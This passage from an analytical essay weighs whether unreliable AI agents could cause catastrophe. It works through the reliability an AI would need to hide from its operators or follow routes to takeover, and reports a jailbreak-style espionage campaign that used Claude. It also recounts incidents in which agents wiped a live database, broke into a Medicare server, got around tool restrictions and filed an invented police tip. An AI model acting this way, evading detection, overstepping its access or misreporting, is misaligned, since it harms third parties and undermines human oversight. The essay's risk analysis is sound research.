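| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 0.1% |
| Weibull, shape 0.7 | 5.3 hours | 4 minutes | 3% |
| Log-logistic | 5.3 hours | 8 minutes | 12% |

A task of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Anyone who thinks today's agents have no chance at such a task is assuming a constant hazard. Under the other two curves, success is 30 to 120 times as likely. But those curves also imply that a task must be shorter for an agent to do it almost without fail.

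We can't tell from the existing data which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven. In his fits, the Weibull gave 99% horizons one twentieth as long as the log-logistic did, a far larger difference than in the table. Ord called these horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that testers would need more than 10,000 tasks to measure a failure rate of one in 10,000.

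### What happens inside a task

Hamilton took the falling hazard to mean that an agent that has survived the first part of a task probably won't fail later. That would weaken the argument from compounding errors, because agents would get safer the longer they ran. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves can't show this.

Suppose that at every length half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 5 hours. At 10 hours the agent completes 93% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, or 59% overall. At 20 hours it completes 87% and 6%, or 47% overall. If the hazard were constant across the whole set, the agent would complete only 0.59², or 35%, at 20 hours. The hazard is constant within each task, but it seems to fall across the set because the successes increasingly come from the easy tasks.

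Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao shows that a log-logistic curve could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%, easily meet this condition. The same curve could even come from tasks in which the hazard rises, as it would if mistakes piled up.

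Repeated runs of the same task give more information. Under a constant hazard, completing a five-hour task twice is as hard as completing a ten-hour task of the same kind once. More generally, if M(t) is pass^2 for tasks of length t, then in Zhao's model:

M(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

Comparing the two curves therefore gives k for the individual tasks. When Zhao made this comparison with METR's public records, none of the main analyses showed a falling hazard. In the newer release, nine of the ten leading models appeared to have a rising hazard. But none did when he used only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, so the evidence for a rise is weak.

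Even this method works only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a separate one-hour task. Zhao tested that assumption with chains of arithmetic. Each chain starts from a number, and each step multiplies the last result by one listed number and adds another. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 chains, each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and ran each version eight times. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

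The result held in three more experiments. The drop was 9 to 16 percentage points each time on Qwen3-8B, and 31.5 points on a second model with chains of 48 and 96 steps. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 word fragments.

So LeCun's e can grow with the length of the task, even for the same model, which makes long tasks harder than his formula implies. But when Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell to about what it had been on short chains. Splitting a long task into parts can therefore avoid some of the difficulty, provided that something confirms the result of each part before the next begins. Zhao tested small models on sums, so the size of the effect may be quite different for an agent like Claude or GPT-6 Astra working on a project.

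### The trend in time horizons

Whichever curve is right, models have been completing longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) got a similar figure, 196 days, when it updated its tasks in January. By November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

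This gives a rough estimate of how long it takes to add each nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, on tasks of this kind. With a constant hazard, an extra nine at a given task length takes 3.3 doublings, or about two years at the old pace and one year at the new one. With a Weibull shape of 0.7, it takes 4.7 doublings, or about 17 months at the new pace. Errors could then block long tasks for decades only if the trend stopped or did not apply to the tasks that matter.

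The trend is more solid than the horizons themselves. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and is close to Witkin's worry that the timing errors grow with task length.

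Doublings of the time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks are for 26 AI systems and found almost no increase in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The early growth from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier to achieve than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This can't explain the recent doublings, because the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

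A bigger limitation is that most of METR's long tasks have answers that a program can check, and these are also the easiest tasks to train on. In November METR added some tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems that its researchers might use, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

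Models have made some progress even at designing tests. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But METR has only a few such tasks, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are also estimates, which makes the figure of 27 hours too uncertain to rely on heavily.

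### The tasks that AI companies give their own agents

Real work is messier than a benchmark, and two AI companies have begun to publish how their agents do at it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks that its researchers hand to agents. These are the shares that agents completed without anyone stepping in, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026):

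| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A horizon of 27 hours would suggest much higher rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from this data and Google's that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. For the same models, the task lengths he derives from METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long. For September's best models, the derived length was 26.7 hours, which is 177 times the Google figure and 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI.

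The larger ratios depend heavily on the extrapolation. Naam's 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is almost exactly the 50% horizon that METR measured in November. For earlier models, the 80% horizon was between a quarter and a fourteenth of the 50% horizon. If that pattern held, the 80% horizon would be roughly 2 to 7 hours, or about 7 to 45 times the companies' figures. That gap is still very large, and it supports engineers who say that benchmark results don't match what they see at work.

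OpenAI's own figures help explain the gap between its horizon and METR's. In October, doubling the length of a task cut success from 46% to 35%, whereas a constant hazard would have cut it to about 21%. A Weibull curve through the two October figures has a shape parameter of about 0.45, a 50% horizon of a little over 2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes. OpenAI's horizon is therefore about a twelfth of METR's at 50% success, but the gap is much larger at 80%, where Naam makes his comparison.

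Going by Zhao's argument, the curve may be this flat because the tasks vary greatly in difficulty. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. An 80% horizon of ten minutes could mean that about a fifth of even the short tasks are of a kind agents can't do, rather than that agents typically break down after ten minutes.

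Some of those tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. If 15% were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

Curves fitted separately to the March and October figures also imply fast growth. OpenAI's 50% horizon rises from about 35 minutes to a little over 2 hours, doubling roughly every three and a half months. This is very close to METR's rate, though OpenAI's horizons are much shorter. The estimate rests on two figures for each month, and the March horizon is well below the length of the shortest tasks in the data. OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated, so part of the rise may come from people learning which tasks to do themselves. Naam looks at 80% success between June and October and finds much slower growth than the forecasts predicted.

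People still correct some of the errors. Fortune (2026) reports that in September, more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

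### Checking each step

Engineers rarely get long processes to work by making every step perfect. They check the steps and redo the bad ones. If a checker catches a share c of the errors and the agent repeats each step that it rejects, the chance of getting through n steps is about:

(1 − e × (1 − c))^n

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes a thousand steps without error in 37% of attempts. With a checker that catches nine errors in ten, the figure rises to 90%. This adds little rework, since the agent has to redo only about one step in a thousand, plus any that the checker rejects by mistake. An agent that notices its own errors gets the same benefit if it catches the same share of them.

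The checker has to catch a larger share of errors as the task gets longer. Over a million steps, the same agent would make about a thousand errors, and the checker would have to catch 99.99% of them for a 90% chance of success.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system using GPT-4.1-mini, a small and already dated model, had solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs without making a mistake. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves.

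They split the work into single moves. Each call to the model contained the rules, a strategy and the current position, and asked only for the next move. The system asked repeatedly until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other. It also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because a confused model tends to produce both. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one rival answer, the chance that the right one gets k votes ahead first is:

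1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With an error rate of 0.2%, a million single answers would almost certainly include a mistake. If each answer must instead win by two votes, the whole task has a 1.5% chance of success. Requiring a lead of three votes raises that chance to 99% with very little extra work, so LeCun's formula does not rule out success on long tasks where this method applies.

However, the puzzle suits the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Every step was small and had one right answer, and the current position contained all the information the model needed. Few real projects can be split up like that, and deciding how to split one can also go wrong.

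### Checking mathematics

A proof is a better test, since one wrong line can ruin it and finding the argument takes planning. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore produced nothing worth publishing on most of them, and OpenAI could discard those attempts.

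About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that works on computer-checked mathematics. A program such as Lean checks each line of the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow, so an error is about as easy to catch in a long proof as in a short one. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

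OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. The Rundown AI reports that a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, which is how engineers expect errors to spread. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day and made more fixes later in the month. Still, three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate for work that needs long chains of exact reasoning, and people found the error within a day of publication.

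### Where voting and checking fail

Voting, like having one AI check another, works only if the errors differ. Suppose that at one step the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise. Accepting an answer only once it leads by three votes reduces the chance of getting that step right from 40% to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to under 2%. More votes therefore make failure at that step more likely, and one such step in a million is enough to ruin the whole task.

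Shared errors seem to be common on realistic tasks. Zhao cites the paper Fithian worked on, which found that all of a model's runs at a given METR task had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, that figure would have been about 60%. In some of these cases every run succeeded, but many of the failures must be repeated ones, which more attempts at the same task won't fix.

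Many kinds of work can't be checked by a program like Lean. Tests can show that code does what its author thought to test, but not that the author was building the right thing. The only way to check a research direction, a business plan or a guess about how a rival will react is to wait and see what happens. METR also found models weakest on these tasks. When models designed tests for METR, people on its staff saw that the designs weren't good enough, but a vote among copies of the same model might well have approved them.

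## How much reliability a catastrophe would require

Premise 2 of the engineers' argument is that a catastrophe would need long, accurate, coordinated action by AI systems. This is true of some routes to catastrophe but not others, depending mostly on the consequences of a single failure.

If a hacker's AI agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a system on each try, its chance of getting in at least once over 500 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If another agent is hiding from the company that runs it, and each action has an independent 1% chance of giving it away, its chance of staying hidden for 500 actions is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. How reliable an agent must be therefore depends on whether it can keep trying after a failure or must avoid failing even once.

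The hacker's result requires that failed attempts take few resources and go unnoticed. If the system's owners see the first few attempts, they may close the hole before the agent finds it. The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the 1% is an average over many targets, of which one in a hundred can always be breached and the rest never can. Then 500 tries against a single target succeed only 1% of the time, while one try against each of 500 targets still succeeds about 99% of the time. Such an agent would be useful to a criminal who will take any victim, but not to a spy who needs the files of one particular ministry.

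The same kind of dependence helps the hidden agent. If one network in a hundred catches every action and the others catch none, an agent that stays inside one network has a 99% chance of remaining hidden, however many times it acts.

### Failing quietly

Most plans involve both cheap failures and ruinous ones. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that it fails in a way that leads somebody to stop the attacker for good. If all other failures cost nothing and the attacker can keep trying, the chance of succeeding before that happens is s/(s + d). For a plan with m stages, each needing one success, it is:

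(s/(s + d))^m

If every failure leads somebody to stop the attacker, s + d is 1 and this becomes LeCun's formula for compounding errors. If most failures go unnoticed, the result depends on the ratio of s to d:

| Successes per ruinous failure | 1 stage | 10 stages | 100 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 91% | 39% | 0.007% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

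An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts but gets caught every time it fails would complete a 100-stage plan about 0.003% of the time. An agent that succeeds on only 1% of attempts but gets caught on one in 100,000 would complete the same plan about 90% of the time, though it would need about 10,000 attempts.

A long hostile plan therefore needs reliability mainly in avoiding ruinous mistakes. Success rates on tax or banking tasks measure something closer to s, and we can learn little about d from them. The formula favors the attacker in one respect, because it assumes unlimited time and a fixed d, whereas defenders often learn from the failures they notice.

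### Routes where one success may be enough

An unreliable model can still help hackers break into organisations if they can discard its failures, as one real campaign shows. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

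The attackers told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive testing, and gave it small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and preparing a way in, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In a shorter account, Anthropic writes that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Some security specialists doubted how automated the operation was, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

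Claude also hallucinated. It often overstated its findings, claimed to have login details that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Hallucination therefore hindered the campaign without preventing it. An invented password is easy to detect because it doesn't work. A handful of successes among 30 targets would be unacceptable in accounting, but it can be enough in espionage, because the spy keeps whatever the successful intrusions produce. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had stolen data, and there are signs that it had passed its access to other teams.

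Some of the evidence favours the engineers. The attackers kept going long enough for Anthropic to notice them. People also chose the targets and made the most important decisions, so the campaign doesn't show that Claude could have planned or sustained it alone. But it took place over a year ago, and people had directed the work much more closely in the hacking that Anthropic reported a few months earlier.

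Someone planning mass murder could combine an AI's skills with human patience and judgement in the same way. The number of people trying would matter too. If 1,000 groups each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing mass deaths with AI's help, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 63%. Those figures are invented, and real groups' chances aren't independent, because a shortage of materials or expertise would hold many of them back at once. Trial and error is also harder with physical weapons than with hacking, because each failed attempt takes time and money, and may injure the person making the weapon or attract the police. Cantrill's experience of how long it takes to find faults in hardware is more reassuring here than it is for attacks carried out entirely on computers.

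### Skorburg's four routes to a takeover

The four takeover routes that Skorburg considers differ in the kind of reliability they need.

In the route Skorburg calls Capture, AIs become indispensable to officials and pursue effective strategies for a long time despite failures and opposition. This doesn't require them to be right every time. A politician may keep an adviser who has made several bad mistakes, especially if rivals are also making mistakes. The AIs would mainly need to recover from errors and remain more useful than the alternatives. Skorburg doubts they could, because AI is improving much more slowly in social and political settings than in maths and coding.

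In the Underground, an AI runs a criminal enterprise for months or years without getting caught. The 0.7% figure fits this route best, since a single exposed action could end the enterprise. However, an AI could run several separate operations. If each of ten had an independent 90% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one survived would be 65%. Operations run by copies of the same model would probably work in similar ways, so investigators who learned to recognise one might quickly find the rest.

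The Turn begins with a long period of good behaviour. This may be easier than it sounds, because an AI could behave well simply by doing its job. But it might reveal its intentions by accident. If the chance of doing so were one in a billion per conversation, and its copies had a billion conversations a day, there would be a 63% chance of at least one slip on the first day. Somebody would still have to recognise the slip. Ordinary unreliability might help hide it, because AI systems regularly produce strange or false statements, and people could easily dismiss a revealing one as another glitch. After turning on people, the AI would need robots that could manage without human supply chains. Errors that go unnoticed wouldn't help much there, since factories and power stations have to work.

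The Cold War has the strictest requirement, because Skorburg thinks it would require compromising every computer on Earth at once. If there were ten billion computers and an attack worked on 99.9999% of them, 10,000 would still be free. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in 6–12 months, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Even that would fall short of Skorburg's condition, because some computers aren't connected to the internet. An attacker might not need every computer, though, if the ones it controlled ran enough of the world's communications and power supplies. Franzen worries less about AI killing humanity than about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

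When Skorburg first set out the case for doom, he reasoned that blocking one route to catastrophe would leave the others open. Four independent routes with a 1% chance each would add up to a risk of almost 4%. He then replied to his own argument that the routes aren't independent, since unreliability would block all four. This is a good reply as long as AIs are bad at hiding, running physical industry and recovering from errors. But those are different abilities, and AIs could acquire one of them many years before the others.

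### When the malfunction is the disaster

A malfunction can also cause a catastrophe directly. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely. They are more concerned about accidents that could kill many people, potentially millions, such as unexpected behaviour by an AI built into nuclear strike technology. They expect such accidents to be more likely with flawed, less intelligent AI than with superintelligent AI. They point out that the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* needed only a list of conditions stored on tape.

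Premise 2 is backwards for this route, because greater reliability makes the catastrophe less likely. Suppose a system assesses 100 possible signs of an attack every day and wrongly orders a launch once in every million assessments. It would be 99.9999% reliable, far more reliable than agents have been on realistic work. The chance of a mistaken launch order would still be about 3.6% in a year and 31% in ten years.

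A person who reviewed each order and stopped 99% of the mistaken ones would reduce the ten-year risk of a launch to about 0.4%. But mistaken orders would come only about once every 27 years, so the reviewer would probably never have seen one, would have good reason to trust the machine, and might have only minutes to decide. Nobody could know in advance whether the reviewer would stop 99% of mistaken orders or 50%.

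Engineers can fairly answer that nobody sensible would give that kind of authority to a system known to fail often. The danger is greatest when a system has worked well for long enough to win people's trust but still makes rare, terrible mistakes. The danger also depends on what governments connect to their weapons. Richards and colleagues think nearly everyone could agree to keep autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command, and such an agreement would help however reliable the systems were.

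An AI that only advised officials could still contribute to a nuclear war. PAXsims' *Simulation and gaming miscellany, 21 September 2026* (2026) points to a wargame between two nuclear-armed rivals in which Dustin League and William Dawson used AI players to study when and why AI resorts to nuclear weapons. A simulation can't show whether real officials would follow such advice. But it raises a problem that greater consistency wouldn't solve, since an adviser that always recommended a nuclear strike would be perfectly consistent.

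### Decisive and accumulative risk

A takeover and an accidental nuclear war are both sudden. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the risk of an abrupt event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline "decisive". She contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission looks minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

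Kasirzadeh describes how a small fault could spread. One AI system makes an error and other systems compound it, as when a trading mistake sets off automatic responses across a financial market. The results may feed back into the first system and make its errors worse. Past some threshold, a disturbance that people could once have absorbed brings down the whole network. She applies this to the economy, politics and the military, where trouble in one can spread to the others.

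Small harms accumulate only if people don't repair them fast enough. Suppose a society starts with a resilience score of 100, and an ordinary crisis would destroy it if the score fell to 40. If AI-related failures take away 12 points a year and repairs restore 10, the score reaches 40 after 30 years. If the failures take away only 9 points a year, repairs keep up and the score never falls that far. The comparison with climate change may therefore mislead, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, while hospitals and companies often fix the faults they find. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to determine where the thresholds lie. Her paper shows how an accumulative catastrophe could happen, but not that one is likely.

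Skorburg uses her distinction to argue that the gap between capability and reliability protects people from decisive risk while adding to accumulative risk. His main worry, that institutions will hand work over to AI and be unable to take it back, is an accumulative risk. Each change may be sensible by itself, but over time an organisation could lose the staff, skills and procedures it would need to resume the work.

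The claim about accumulative risk is only partly convincing. Unreliable systems would certainly cause more of the errors that spread from one system to another. But much of the damage in Kasirzadeh's own scenario, set in 2040, comes from AI that works very well. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new jobs haven't appeared at scale because AI systems handle their own maintenance. Systems that finish only a third of a bank's customer service tasks couldn't do that. The scenario also includes mass surveillance and personalised propaganda, which tolerate errors better but would still be more effective with better technology. Unreliability would therefore reduce some accumulative risks and increase others, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

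The distinction exposes a gap in premise 2, which assumes that the AI is an attacker with a plan. If a society gradually comes to depend on faulty systems, there may be no plan for unreliability to disrupt. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh similarly argues that a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne would have to become more complicated to include slower mechanisms.

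### Sustained success against resistance

Engineers can accept nearly all of this and still argue that extinction is different from serious damage. A hacker who steals a database has succeeded, whatever happens next. To kill everyone or take control permanently, an AI would have to keep succeeding while billions of people tried to stop it. After the first open attack, people would watch for more, change passwords, cut connections and shut down data centres. In the formula, d would rise sharply, and the number of stages might rise too. Witkin's doubts about a takeover, expressed in Arachne, are strongest on this point.

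Richards and colleagues also observe that people supply AI with its electricity, raw materials, chips and cables. An AI that killed them would soon stop running unless machines had already taken over mining, shipping, power generation and manufacturing. A superintelligent AI would presumably understand this and want to keep people alive. Automating all those industries would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step.

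This is the strongest part of the case for premise 2, and it doesn't depend on any particular benchmark, but it has two weaknesses. First, the checkpoints protect people only if people use them, and each company that automates a mine or a factory will have ordinary commercial reasons to go ahead. Second, the argument about resistance holds only if people know there is something to resist. An AI that caused no open conflict until it controlled what it needed would face much less opposition at each stage.

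It would, however, have to avoid discovery for all of that time. The argument that an AI would need people also doesn't apply equally to every catastrophe. An AI could take permanent control while keeping people alive to run the power stations, so that outcome requires less than extinction does. Mass deaths require even less. A nuclear accident doesn't require a hostile AI, and a human attacker who uses AI to kill on a large scale doesn't need to defeat the survivors.

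## Harm done by unreliable agents and the limits placed on them

AI agents have not accidentally caused a catastrophe, but in cases documented in detail they have deleted a customer's data, broken into a government server and sent the police a false report. An engineer could take these cases as further proof that agents don't work properly, while someone afraid of AI could take them as early, small versions of a disaster. Who is right depends partly on whether the agent failed at its task or completed it in a way nobody had allowed.

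### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software executives, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it then ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

Lemkin discovered the loss quickly because he was working with the agent every day. When he asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked, which is poor evidence of what went on inside the model. It also wrote that he couldn't get the data back, but he restored the database with Replit's rollback feature, so the lasting harm was lost time and bad publicity.

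Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, as careful software teams had done for decades. Lemkin's freeze had been only an instruction in a conversation, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it.

### A search for Medicare figures

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a server belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models.

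Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency. It then turned to the website where Services Australia publishes Medicare statistics, and found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file.

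OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). However, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three government systems besides the website were potentially compromised.

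OpenAI's security staff had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. They emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for public tip-offs, and nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after the email, three months after the break-in itself. The main consequences so far have been repairs, a government taskforce and a review.

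### Claude on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- used link shorteners, which give a web page a second address, to get past limits on its tool for fetching pages;
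- submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. According to PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum that summarised the report, the cases described in detail arose in ordinary work such as web searches, data collection and scientific analysis. Most were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude couldn't finish a task within the restrictions and went around them instead of stopping.

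On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip through the page's form for witnesses. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026), prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description.

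The notification went to the police department's spam folder, and nobody passed the tip to investigators. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all its cases to be minimal. That seems fair, although in this case the impact was limited partly because the notification went to spam. A believable false witness can waste a detective's time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

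### Blunders and skilled trespass

The deleted database and the false tip were blunders. Replit's agent deleted part of the project it was helping to build, then gave wrong advice about how to recover it. Haiku invented a witness statement about a killing because the police web page had a form on it. Forms on police and shop websites look much alike, and a system that treats them the same way is brittle in the engineering sense.

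The Medicare break-in and most of Claude's other actions were not blunders of that kind. After one route failed, OpenAI's agent tried another, found a security hole in a server and used it to get what it was looking for. As technical work, this was competent. An engineer would log both the break-in and the deleted database as failures, so anyone who judged the agents' abilities by counting log entries would underestimate them.

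The agent lacked the judgement that Archer and Suhendra find missing in such cases, or at least didn't act on it. But this failure doesn't make an agent less able to break into things, so it doesn't support premise 2.

How often agents act without authorisation depends heavily on their situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

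Trespass that serious looks far rarer across a wider range of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to the UK test. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found four cases in which Claude had gained access to outsiders' systems, all already known to Anthropic, and nothing else as serious. In all four, Claude was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it was in a simulation, but somebody had mistakenly given it internet access.

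None of these incidents came close to catastrophe. No deaths or injuries have been reported. The agents reached an unfinished app, a statistics website, a tip form and some poorly secured servers, none of which controlled anything lethal. Even in the four break-ins, Anthropic found that Claude kept to the exercise it had been given and never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. An AI attempting a takeover would have to depart from its assigned task, coordinate with other agents and hide its actions, and keep doing so while people tried to stop it.

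### Many small errors

Many small mistakes could still add up to serious harm. Carlini argued this in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, which he wrote in March 2025, in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. He knows models' weaknesses well, and they make him more worried.

Carlini expects companies to give AI systems jobs that the systems can't do properly. Models are cheap and can work at all hours, and some managers will believe exaggerated claims about what they can do, so companies may use them even where people would do the job better. Carlini wrote that a model given a job beyond its ability won't report the problem and then learn, as a person usually will. His examples include screening tenants and job applicants, where people wrongly rejected by a model can't find out why.

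That description is now slightly out of date. Gemini 4 Carbon declines most of the factual questions it can't answer, and the best agents can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game as they play. But Carlini's economic argument doesn't depend on models being as unreliable as they were in 2025, because the number of errors is the number of decisions multiplied by the error rate. If a new model halves the error rate and companies respond by giving it ten times as many decisions, there will be five times as many errors.

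Carlini thinks a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people is entirely plausible. Among 300 million people, that would be a little over $3 each, too little for most of them to complain about and perhaps too little to notice. He isn't especially worried about a single failure that costs billions, because he presumes companies will guard against it.

The multiplication leaves out the errors that people would have made in the same jobs. Waymo's cars crash, but human drivers would have injured more people over the same distance. Carlini's worry applies mainly where a company accepts worse work because it is cheaper.

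Small errors would also add up to a catastrophe only slowly. If AI systems made two billion medical decisions a year, one in every 2,000 would have to be fatal for them to kill a million people a year. Doctors would hopefully notice long before then, though Epic's sepsis model spread widely before outsiders found its faults. Carlini treats errors of this kind as a separate harm that is more likely than extinction and still very bad, and he doesn't claim that they would lead to extinction.

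Carlini's essay also describes a 2019 dinner that bears on the engineers' argument. OpenAI held it to discuss the risks of GPT-2, an early language model, and Carlini went on Google's behalf to argue that OpenAI was being too cautious. He was right that GPT-2 would do no damage, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons, since GPT-2 was harmless only because it was "a bumbling incompetent fool". The people at the dinner who worried about later models had the better argument. He had inferred too much from GPT-2, which is the mistake that premise 3 is supposed to prevent.

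### What companies let agents do

Engineers can reasonably reply to Carlini that people who know a system is unreliable don't trust it with much. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, for which Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in full or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% said it took fewer than five.

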